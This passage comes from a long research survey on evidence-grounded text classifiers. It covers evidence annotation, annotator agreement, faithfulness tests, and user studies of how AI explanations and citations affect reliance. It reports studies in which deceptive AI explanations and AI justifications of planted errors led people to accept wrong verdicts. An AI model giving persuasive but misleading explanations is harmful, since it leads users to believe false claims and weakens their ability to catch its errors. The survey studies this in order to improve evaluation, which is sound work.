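The missing support was usually in the text the model had received. When another language model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent. Explicitly requesting complete support in the prompt also helped most models.

Smaller models still have trouble copying text exactly. In *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, 93 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 42 per cent for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were accurate paraphrases or differences in formatting. Neither study examined whether classifiers give wrong verdicts more often when their evidence is bad.

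### What an annotator has to record

A highlighted sentence shows only that somebody thought it relevant. To make the link between evidence and verdict checkable, an annotator has to record five things:

1. **The sentences that support the verdict.** Numbering the sentences in advance avoids copying errors. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project on exaggerated scientific claims, does this for language models that act as annotators.
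2. **Whether those sentences are enough.** A second person can test this by reading only the marked sentences and choosing a verdict.
3. **Any other set of sentences that would be enough.** The annotator should keep each set separate, since some sets contain one sentence and others need two or more together.
4. **Evidence against the verdict.** For Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, annotators marked parts of Wikipedia passages as supporting or refuting a claim about climate change and left the rest unmarked.
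5. **The reason for a verdict of "not enough information".** The annotator should record which text they read, which sentences came closest and which part of the claim remains open.

When the FEVER annotators chose "not enough information", they gave only that label, as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains. An empty evidence field could mean either that the text contains no evidence or that the annotator stopped looking.

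### A correct quotation that scores zero

In an invented example, an annotator checks the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 against a local history that confirms it twice. Sentence 3 is "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932", and sentence 9 is "When it opened in 1932, the bridge was the longest in the county". Either sentence is enough to confirm the claim, but the annotator marks only sentence 3 before moving on to the next claim.

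A model answers "supported" and quotes sentence 9. The verdict is right and the quotation proves it, but the score counts one wrong sentence and one missed sentence:

F1 = 2 × 0 / (2 × 0 + 1 + 1) = 0

Adding sentence 9 to the same set of marks only partly solves the problem. A model that quotes only one of the two sentences still scores 2 / (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67, as if its evidence were incomplete. If the annotator instead records each sentence as a separate set and the program takes the best match, quoting either one scores 1.

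Annotators of real datasets miss valid evidence. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, without time limits, for every sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of FEVER claims. The experts' sets included 95.4 per cent of the evidence that ordinary annotators had marked, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.4 per cent of the experts' evidence. After a competition using the dataset, volunteers checked some of the evidence from answers that had counted as wrong. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that they found 308 new sets of valid evidence, 280 of them single sentences.

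Elbakian and Carton found something similar. For 369 items, GPT-4 had found little of the marked evidence. On 223 of these, it gave the right verdict both when the researchers pointed out the marked evidence and when they deleted it. Elbakian and Carton infer that the documents contained other usable evidence, though some of these verdicts could also have come from memory or a lucky guess, as the fact-checking results suggest. The marked evidence still mattered overall, since deleting it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on every dataset, for example from 0.843 to 0.633 on SciFact.

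Finding every sufficient set in advance is slow. It is cheaper to mark one set and have people check only the quotations that don't match it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of persuasive images, gives a rough idea of the cost. Three people spending a minute each on an explanation would cost about $0.60 at $12 an hour, compared with about $0.017 for a language model. Lawyers and doctors would cost far more, and difficult passages take longer than a minute.

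### Agreement between annotators

Annotators may leave most of a text unmarked, so two of them can agree on nearly every word without agreeing on much evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90 per cent of words and would agree on 80 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, handles more than two annotators.

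Five FEVER annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.68, and annotators of a similar Chinese dataset, *CFEVER* (2024), reached 0.79. Agreement on evidence varies more. Brandl and Eberle's three annotators averaged only 0.36 on climate claims. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given, so it was hard to tell which figures counted as evidence. On news articles about forced labour, by contrast, two annotators both marked 73 per cent of the words that either had marked.

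The instructions also affect agreement. For *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) asked two annotators per claim to highlight the smallest passage that supported or refuted it, and the part that convinced them most. Across 186 Czech and Slovak claims, the two sets of highlights had an average F1 of 48 out of 100. People can reasonably differ over which of two good sentences is more convincing, so this low agreement does not mean that either annotator was wrong.

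Two of the language models tested scored 55 and 56 against one set of annotations, higher than the agreement between people. However, those scores exclude every item for which a model failed to copy the text correctly. One model, Mixtral, failed on 61.8 per cent of items. The annotators didn't have this problem because they highlighted the text directly.

Language models can also judge whether a given quotation is sufficient. On 70 of Zhang and colleagues' clinical cases, the judge model's agreement with two human annotators (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was close to the annotators' agreement with each other (0.85). Both annotators also co-wrote the paper. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, most models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappas between 0.2 and 0.4) on whether extracts explained a court's decision, and even those figures are unreliable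 because they come from just 30 documents. Developers therefore need to test a model against human judgements on their own task before using it to replace annotators.

### Human-marked evidence in deletion tests

Marks that satisfy people can still do badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both measures to human-marked evidence in six datasets. Removing the marked words from the input to RoBERTa, their most accurate model, lowered the probability it gave its verdict by only about 0.3 to 0.5 on average. Keeping only the marked words usually reduced RoBERTa's confidence more than it reduced the confidence of simpler models based on word counts.

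Four of their examples illustrate the causes. (They report sufficiency on a reversed scale, which the table converts back into a fall in probability.)

| Text and marks | Fall with only the marked words | Fall without the marked words | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about when the album *No Way Out* appeared; the marks omit its title | 0.995 | 0.224 | The marks leave out necessary information |
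| A comment with two insults, only one of them marked | 0.000 | 0.001 | The other insult supports the same verdict |
| "A man sits on a couch", with the claim that he is lying down | 0.998 | 0.999 | The model has not learned that the two conflict |
| A friendly comment with nothing marked | 0.029 | 0.000 | The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text |

The annotators caused the problem in the album and insult examples. In the couch example, the marks would be enough for a person, so the model is at fault. The friendly comment shows a flaw in the sufficiency measure, which gives an almost perfect score to an empty set of marks.

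Carton and colleagues correct for this by taking the model's response to an empty text into account. In terms of falls in probability, their correction divides each fall by the fall that occurs when all the text is gone:

share of the text's effect lost = (p(*x*) − p(*r*)) / (p(*x*) − p(empty text))

Suppose a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.99 for the full comment and 0.95 for an empty text. If no words are marked, p(*r*) is also 0.95. The marks then preserve none of the text's effect, since 0.04 / 0.04 = 1, even though a fall of only 0.04 looks excellent.

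Even a real fall in probability may not lower accuracy. On MultiRC, keeping only the marked sentences lowered the probability by about 0.15 on average, but accuracy rose. Deletion scores also changed during training after accuracy had settled. A low score could therefore be due to the marks, the model or when training stopped, and a developer has to inspect examples to find out which.

### What the marks add to training

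Marking evidence takes experts' time, which they could spend labelling more documents. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options on pathology reports from American cancer registries. The models had to identify which of 69 parts of the body a cancer had started in.

The marks came from routine quality control. Specialists reviewed about a tenth of the reports that a program had already coded. When they disagreed with the program, they entered the right diagnosis and highlighted the text that supported it. The average highlight had 14 words and covered about 4 per cent of a report. Preprocessing had erased each highlight's exact position, so the researchers searched for each one in its report. They matched 65,120 directly and another 34,005 after cleaning the text, and dropped 1,744.

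Metzner and colleagues used the highlights as extra training examples, each with the diagnosis as its label. As a control, they added the same number of further labelled reports instead.

| Training data | Standard model, accuracy | Standard model, macro F1 | Phrase-attention model, accuracy | Phrase-attention model, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
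| With 96,679 highlights added | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| With 96,679 reports added | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

The standard model classified roughly 70 more of the 22,012 test reports correctly with the highlights, and roughly 400 more with the additional reports. Adding only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites generally lowered overall performance.

Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. But they compare equal numbers of examples rather than equal amounts of work, and they give no hours or costs. A specialist who has just read a 600-word report can highlight 14 words quickly, whereas a new label requires reading another report. Highlights might therefore compare better per hour than they do in the table. Metzner and colleagues agree that marking the evidence while assigning the label gives the best return.

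To assess explanations, they measured how often the words with the highest attention weights were among those the specialists had highlighted. Training on reports and highlights together produced the most overlap. Adding more reports instead of highlights gave similar overlap for single words but less for phrases. This is at best a small gain in plausibility, and researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a model uses. The results were more encouraging in an earlier experiment from *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), where people judged that the passages a model selected supported its decisions better when it had been trained on marked evidence.

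Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used marks differently. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever a model's attention departed from the marked words:

loss = error on the label + distance between attention and marks

Kamp and colleagues tested four small language models on 14 tasks, including recognising hate speech and finding names of people. Average scores improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, but the gain was consistent across training runs in only ten of those. The largest gain was a 14 per cent rise in BERT's F1 for recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data. They reused existing annotations, so their results do not show how much annotation costs, and they did not ask readers to judge any explanations.

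Both teams hoped that sufficiency would identify the most useful marks. Metzner and colleagues got inconsistent results when they discarded highlights with low sufficiency, and Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between sufficiency and the benefit of training on the marks. On hate speech, training on every word that any annotator had marked usually worked better than training on only the words that all of them had marked, so a developer who keeps only unanimous marks to get cleaner data may discard useful information.

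### Good evidence that the model may not have used

If several people independently agree that a quoted sentence settles a claim, a reader has good reason to accept that the sentence supports the verdict. But these people judge only the text and the verdict, so they would agree just as much if a different model had supplied the quotation. Their agreement can show that the evidence is plausible and correct, but not that it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on it to reach the verdict. Wallat and colleagues draw the same distinction for citations.

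In another experiment, Metzner and colleagues cut the highlighted words from reports, trained models on what remained, and tested them on full reports. The standard model's accuracy was 0.881, compared with 0.885 after training on whole reports, and the phrase-attention model scored 0.900 either way. Models trained only on the highlights scored 0.801 and 0.780. So a model can learn the task almost equally well from text that no specialist highlighted. If it then displayed the specialists' phrases as evidence, it would still get a perfect score for agreement. The models trained on whole reports may have relied on those phrases, but comparing their evidence with the highlights cannot show whether they did.

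Changing the input can help test whether a model used the evidence it quotes. Brandl and Eberle asked four language models to classify film reviews and news articles and then quote their evidence. Masking the quoted words reduced the models' preference for the correct answer at least as much as masking the words that people had marked. This is some evidence that the models used what they quoted. But the result is close to a best case, because the researchers tested only correct classifications and masked the most influential words first. Masking the models' quoted words in random order had a weaker effect.

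The annotators' own reasons are uncertain too. For one set of film reviews that Brandl and Eberle used, annotators received the correct label and then looked for words to support it. Even people who choose a label themselves may not know what led them to it. Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after the experimenters secretly switched their original choices.

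## Readers: whether evidence helps people judge a verdict

Evidence that matches what annotators marked may still not help readers. User studies test this directly, but they give readers three different tasks: guessing which label the model gave, deciding which label is right, and noticing when the model is wrong.

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. One reader can predict all 100 verdicts and always accepts them. This reader gives the right label 80 times but notices none of the 20 errors. A second reader ignores the classifier and judges the reviews alone, agreeing with 75 of its correct verdicts and rejecting 15 of its wrong ones. This reader gives the right label 90 times and notices 15 errors, but matches the classifier's verdict only 80 times. A third reader rejects every verdict, which catches all 20 errors but also rejects the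 80 correct verdicts.

A study therefore has to report how often people accept correct verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a wrong verdict and under-reliance when they reject a correct one.

### Film reviews with most of the words hidden

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, showed 110 crowd workers fragments drawn from 100 film reviews and asked whether each full review was positive or negative. A select-then-predict model chose some of the fragments, each 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of a review, and the rest were random fragments of the same lengths from the same reviews. No worker got the same review twice, because several fragments together would have revealed most of it.

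At 10 per cent, readers scored 0.61 with learned evidence and 0.63 with random fragments. Each score comes from roughly 585 guesses, so a gap of two points is well within chance. Learned evidence pulled ahead as the fragments grew:

| Share of text | Negative reviews, learned | Negative reviews, random | Positive reviews, learned | Positive reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
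| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

(All scores are F1.)

Very short fragments can lose the words that give a phrase its meaning. Shen and colleagues give the example of "life-affirming", which sounds like praise if the "not" before it is cut. Designers of such models usually extract 10 to 30 per cent of a film review because they assume shorter evidence is easier to understand, but these readers' scores levelled off only at around 40 per cent.

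The study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a reader who guessed the right label had also guessed the model's verdict. The results show that longer learned fragments convey the sentiment of a review better than random ones do, but they cannot show whether readers would notice when the model is wrong.

### Reading until the evidence is sufficient

How much people need to read also depends on the order of the evidence. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting it. In the ranking condition, GPT-4o first picked the most informative sentence for a claim, then repeatedly picked the one that added most to those already chosen. Readers revealed one sentence at a time and stopped when they had enough evidence. In the selection condition, a language model chose a fixed set of sentences,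 and readers saw them all at once.

For example, to refute the claim that a band formed in New York City made the album *Telos*, a reader needs one sentence with the band's name and another with the city where it formed, Indianapolis. A third sentence is redundant if it only names the band again.

Five computer science students judged 20 claims in each condition, which makes 100 judgements per condition.

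| | Ranked evidence | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Almost all of the improvement came from readers who would otherwise have been undecided. Some of it may have come from access to more text rather than from the ranking. Readers in the ranking condition could keep reading through all the available sentences, whereas readers with a fixed set could not see sentences the model had left out. Giving the second group a button for more text would have separated the effect of ranking from that of access.

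Readers in both conditions of the experiment saw a claim and evidence but no verdict from a model, and no group saw only a label. The experiment therefore tests how well people can work out the right answer from evidence, not whether evidence keeps them from accepting a model's wrong verdict.

### Adding support to an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison with bare answers. In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with three links to web pages, with an explanation, or with both. The questions were deliberately hard, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

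| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Designers would want both effects, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When answers came without explanations or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

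The best format depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and at that accuracy people gave correct final answers 52.6 per cent of the time with links alone, 51.5 per cent with links and an explanation, and 44.5 per cent with bare answers. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would do better with links and an explanation (74.2 per cent) than with links alone (69.2 per cent). The two formats would do equally well at a system accuracy of about 57 per cent. A developer with an accurate system who measures only final accuracy would therefore choose links with an explanation, even though people miss more of the system's errors with that format.

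Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied classifier-style verdicts in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated how likely each of 20 news headlines or trivia statements was to be true, then saw a verdict of "true" or "false" and could revise the rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw reasons for each verdict, written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

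Wrong verdicts with reasons increased people's belief in false headlines, and their doubt about true ones, more than wrong verdicts alone did. Wrong verdicts with reasons were even more persuasive than correct verdicts with reasons. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect participants. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict convinced people less.

Danry and colleagues filtered the explanations for quality, so the experiment shows the effect of polished explanations rather than of average errors. Their labels also deserve some caution, because one of the printed examples treats as true the claim that a plane's black box is black, and labels as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if participants received that item as printed, the "deceptive" explanation would have made those it persuaded more accurate.

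### Quotations without a verdict

Both experiments added links or free text to an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, tested different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, copied out relevant quotations, wrote an argument about each claim in the sentence, and gave a judgement with a confidence score. Separate groups, averaging about 72 people, received different parts of this output or no help.

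The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. People working alone were right 71.3 per cent of the time where the fact-checker was right and 61.5 per cent of the time where it was wrong. Showing people search results and quotations, with no judgement or argument, raised their accuracy to 79.3 per cent where the fact-checker was right and did not significantly change it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0 per cent). Any other format that helped people where the fact-checker was right also made them less accurate where it was wrong.

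When people saw the quotations, the argument and the judgement together, they were right on 86 per cent of the sentences the fact-checker got right. Their overall accuracy was 69.8 per cent, which implies that they were right on only about 45 per cent of the sentences it got wrong, well below the accuracy of people without help. Seeing the judgement alone also improved accuracy when the judgement was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was lower than without help, but the drop was not statistically significant.

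These results favour showing evidence, but they do not settle the comparison between a label-only model and an evidence-grounded classifier. An evidence-grounded classifier returns only a judgement and quotations, whereas every group that received both also received the AI's written argument. The argument may have caused the over-reliance, and quotations may be harmless alongside a judgement. Or the judgement may change how people read the quotations.

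The benefit also depended on the readers' skill. By a later round, the unaided accuracy of people from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with its confidence score made them significantly less accurate.

### Errors that overall accuracy hides

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, show that people can be similarly accurate but behave very differently. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had told a language model to produce. One group of 54 had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs closest in wording to the answer, and the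 last had a justification written by a language model.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the rates at which they accepted answers did. Together the two figures reveal how many wrong answers each group accepted. With 30 per cent of answers wrong,

share of wrong answers accepted = (0.30 + acceptance − accuracy) / 0.60

For the group with justifications, this gives (0.30 + 0.865 − 0.808) / 0.60, or about 0.60.

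| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |

Readers with justifications were only 2.3 points less accurate than readers with paragraphs, but they accepted about three times as many wrong answers. Their accuracy stayed close because they also accepted nearly every correct answer. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, readers with justifications would have been the most accurate of the three groups while still accepting most of the wrong answers.

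The instructions partly explain this trust. Irons and colleagues told the last group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. People who believed the check was independent had good reason to rely on it.

Paragraphs had the opposite drawback, as readers who had them rejected about 16 per cent of correct answers, compared with 9 per cent for readers with the whole article. They were especially reluctant to accept lists and summaries, which may draw on more of an article than three paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that people reject an answer when they cannot fully confirm it. That is sensible when evidence is incomplete, but it means that readers can lose confidence in a classifier's correct verdicts if it quotes too little.

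The experiment had no group that received only answers, so it shows which kind of support works best but not whether any support is better than none.

Explanations did less harm when people could also open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict restated with a certainty score.

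People used 73.4 per cent of correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. The low rate for wrong verdicts may be partly because anyone in doubt could easily choose to "do more research" instead of having to call a verdict wrong. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of this caution came from having it.

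### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence that people have to open can help them check a verdict only if they open it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where documents opened with one click on the same screen, 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83 per cent without an explanation, and 55 and 57 per cent with the two kinds of explanation. An explanation in the AI's own words apparently replaced some of the reading.

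People followed Theta's links far less often. They clicked at least one in 26 per cent of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not click. Part of that difference may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so.

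Citations can affect readers who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a search for relevant pages, while others got links from earlier participants' unrelated questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but they trusted answers with relevant citations most.

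People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10 per cent), and checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to reveal a web address. They gave those 193 answers lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues take this to support the theory that people monitor what they distrust, but finding an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show how many false answers the random citations helped people believe.

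### Checkable evidence and persuasive arguments

The experiment on threatened animals is good support for the view, held by Pruthi and colleagues among others, that readers can benefit from evidence the model did not use. An ordinary word-matching search picked the three paragraphs after the AI had answered, with no information about which parts of the article the AI had relied on. People who had these paragraphs still accepted only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

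The search used the wrong answers as queries, so it returned the passages that came closest to supporting them. But these errors contradicted the article. Where the AI had invented a study in Alberta, no paragraph could confirm it, and one that mentioned Scotland would reveal the error. A film review, by contrast, can contain real support for the wrong label. A reader who saw only the praise for the photography in *Saltlight* would have little reason to object to a positive label. None of these experiments tested wrong verdicts backed by genuine but one-sided quotations.

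Arguments in a model's own words are riskier, because they can sway people without giving them anything to check. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" because it is quiet and private, and against it because many people share theirs. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

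| Arguments shown | Social questions: right answers | Wrong answers | Gap | General questions: right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone defends an obvious answer as plausible, readers suspect it is only plausible. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the smaller shifts may reflect different raters.

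In every condition, the arguments made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, on questions that most adults can answer unaided. This happened whether people saw arguments for one side or both. The Google DeepMind team also tried a debate format, with one AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. People who read both arguments were about as accurate as people with no help.

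Sorted quotations from both sides may help readers more than opposing arguments do. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that groups excerpts from scientific papers by whether they support or contradict a claim, and opens each one in its source. Fifteen graduate and medical students reviewed one claim with this interface and another with a tool for questioning papers by chat. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chat tool. Both tools gave access to the same papers, so the difference came from how they presented the evidence. But the new interface also included AI-written notes on how each excerpt related to the claim, so it is hard to attribute the difference to sorting alone.

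An explanation can also contain the evidence a reader needs to reject it. In three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers, the details contradicted the conclusion. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those that had consistent ones.

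There is a good case for showing quotations that the model may not have used, as long as readers can open the surrounding text and the quotations appear without an argument from the model for its verdict. But people may take such quotations for an account of how the model works. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, nine of 16 people thought that ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. One of them treated a citation as an explanation because it implied that the information had come from that source. The planted-word tests showed that a model may cite a passage for other reasons.

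## How to compare an evidence-grounded classifier with a label-only model

Most of the experiments described so far changed the evidence in one or two ways, each with its own models and datasets. A fuller comparison would run one classifier on the same items with six kinds of evidence and record every verdict. Suppose a classifier checks the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 against a local history. It would give a verdict on the claim with each of these in turn:

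1. the sentence it chose itself, "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932"
2. a random sentence of about the same length from the same history, perhaps about the toll
3. a sentence it chose for a different claim, about a museum
4. no evidence at all
5. the sentence that human annotators marked
6. its own sentence with the year changed to 1934

A classifier that reasons from the evidence should answer "supported" when given its own sentence or the annotators' sentence, "refuted" when given the edited year, and "not enough information" when given anything else. Film reviews have no neutral label, so the borrowed sentence should come from a review with the opposite label. A classifier that depends on its evidence would then have to change its label.

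In a select-then-predict or retrieve-then-verify system, a tester can swap the text that reaches the predictor or verifier. When a language model quotes from a whole document, the tester also has to change the document itself, by deleting the quotation, replacing it with another sentence, or editing the year wherever it appears.

| Evidence supplied | Outcome | What it would show | What it would not show |
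|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | Same verdict as with the full document | This evidence is enough for this classifier | That the classifier relied on it when it had everything else |
| Random, same length | As accurate as with its own evidence | Accuracy does not depend on careful selection | That the classifier ignores its input, since random sentences can contain clues |
| Another item's | Verdict stays the same | The verdict does not need this item's evidence | Whether it came from the claim, memory or a habit of preferring one label |
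| Another item's | Verdict changes | The supplied text affects the verdict | That the classifier reasons correctly from good evidence |
| None | Verdict is still right | The claim's wording or prior knowledge can be enough | That the classifier ignores evidence when it has some |
| Human-marked | More accurate than with its own evidence | The selector misses useful text | That the classifier's own evidence is unfaithful |
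| Human-marked | Less accurate than with its own evidence | The classifier uses something the annotators left out, or handles their selection badly | Which of these is the cause |
| Edited | Verdict changes as it should | The edited fact affects the verdict | That nothing else in the text does |
| Edited | Verdict stays the same | The classifier overlooked or overrode the fact | Whether memory or another sentence was responsible |

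Overall accuracy can hide how many wrong verdicts became right and how many right ones became wrong. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical ways of revising a system's answers that both raise accuracy by three points. One corrects 3 per cent of the answers and spoils none, while the other corrects 13 per cent and spoils 10 per cent. In the paper's tests on 25,870 questions, a language model that revised its answers after a search corrected 9 to 13 per cent of them and spoiled about 3 per cent. A tester comparing learned with random evidence should likewise count the items the classifier gets right only with learned evidence and those it gets right only with random evidence.

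### Retraining a classifier and testing a fixed one

Brinner and Zarrieß retrained PubMedBERT for each selector, which tests whether the task needs a careful selection but not whether a finished classifier uses it. A study could test both, and these are invented accuracies for one that did:

| | Tested on learned evidence | Tested on random evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on learned evidence | 80% | 56% |
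| Trained on random evidence | 77% | 78% |

A classifier retrained on random evidence does almost as well as one trained on learned evidence (78 against 80 per cent), so the task hardly depends on which sentences are selected. But the classifier trained on learned evidence loses 24 points when it gets random sentences instead. That drop is the relevant result for someone who uses this classifier and sees its evidence, because the 78 per cent comes from a different classifier.

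The classifier trained on random sentences does no better when it gets good evidence, presumably because it has learned to use scattered clues. Showing carefully chosen sentences beside its verdicts would mislead readers about what the verdicts depend on.

Retraining also adds more chance variation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods of compressing a language model, each of which needs a small sample of text to adjust its settings. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample reversed which method did better. Chance affects classifier training in a similar way, so each row of the table needs several training runs. Testing one finished classifier avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that classifier.

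The 24-point loss may have occurred because the random sentences lack the information the classifier needs, or because the classifier never trained on anything like them and so handles them badly.

### Comparing the chosen evidence with many random sets

A single random selection may be unusually good or bad, so a tester should draw many. In *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built a statistical test on this idea. They first measure the share of the text's effect on a model that remains when the model has only the evidence. This equals one minus the share lost in Carton and colleagues' formula.

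In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore keep (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent, of the full text's effect on the probability. A program repeats the calculation for random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that keep less of the effect than the chosen words do.

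The test also gives a *p*-value:

*p* = (random sets that do at least as well + 1) / (random sets + 1)

If 2 of 99 random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, *p* = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. The formula counts the chosen set as one more draw. If the choice were no better than chance, the chosen set would be equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it would finish in the top three 3 per cent of the time. Without adding 1 to both counts, a set that beat all 99 others would get a *p*-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

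In the film example, the chosen words beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 per cent that Basu and Chakraborty call strong faithfulness. But if the other four sets did at least as well as the chosen words, *p* is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A single text rarely provides much evidence, and a tester who checks hundreds of texts separately will see some pass by luck. To avoid both problems, the tester can draw one random set for every text, average the scores over all texts, and repeat this 99 times. Comparing the average for the chosen evidence with those 99 averages gives one *p*-value for the whole classifier.

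Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, sorting news articles by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 500 texts per task, they compared the top 20 per cent of words, ranked by attention weights or gradients, with 50 random sets of words. The models themselves did not quote any evidence.

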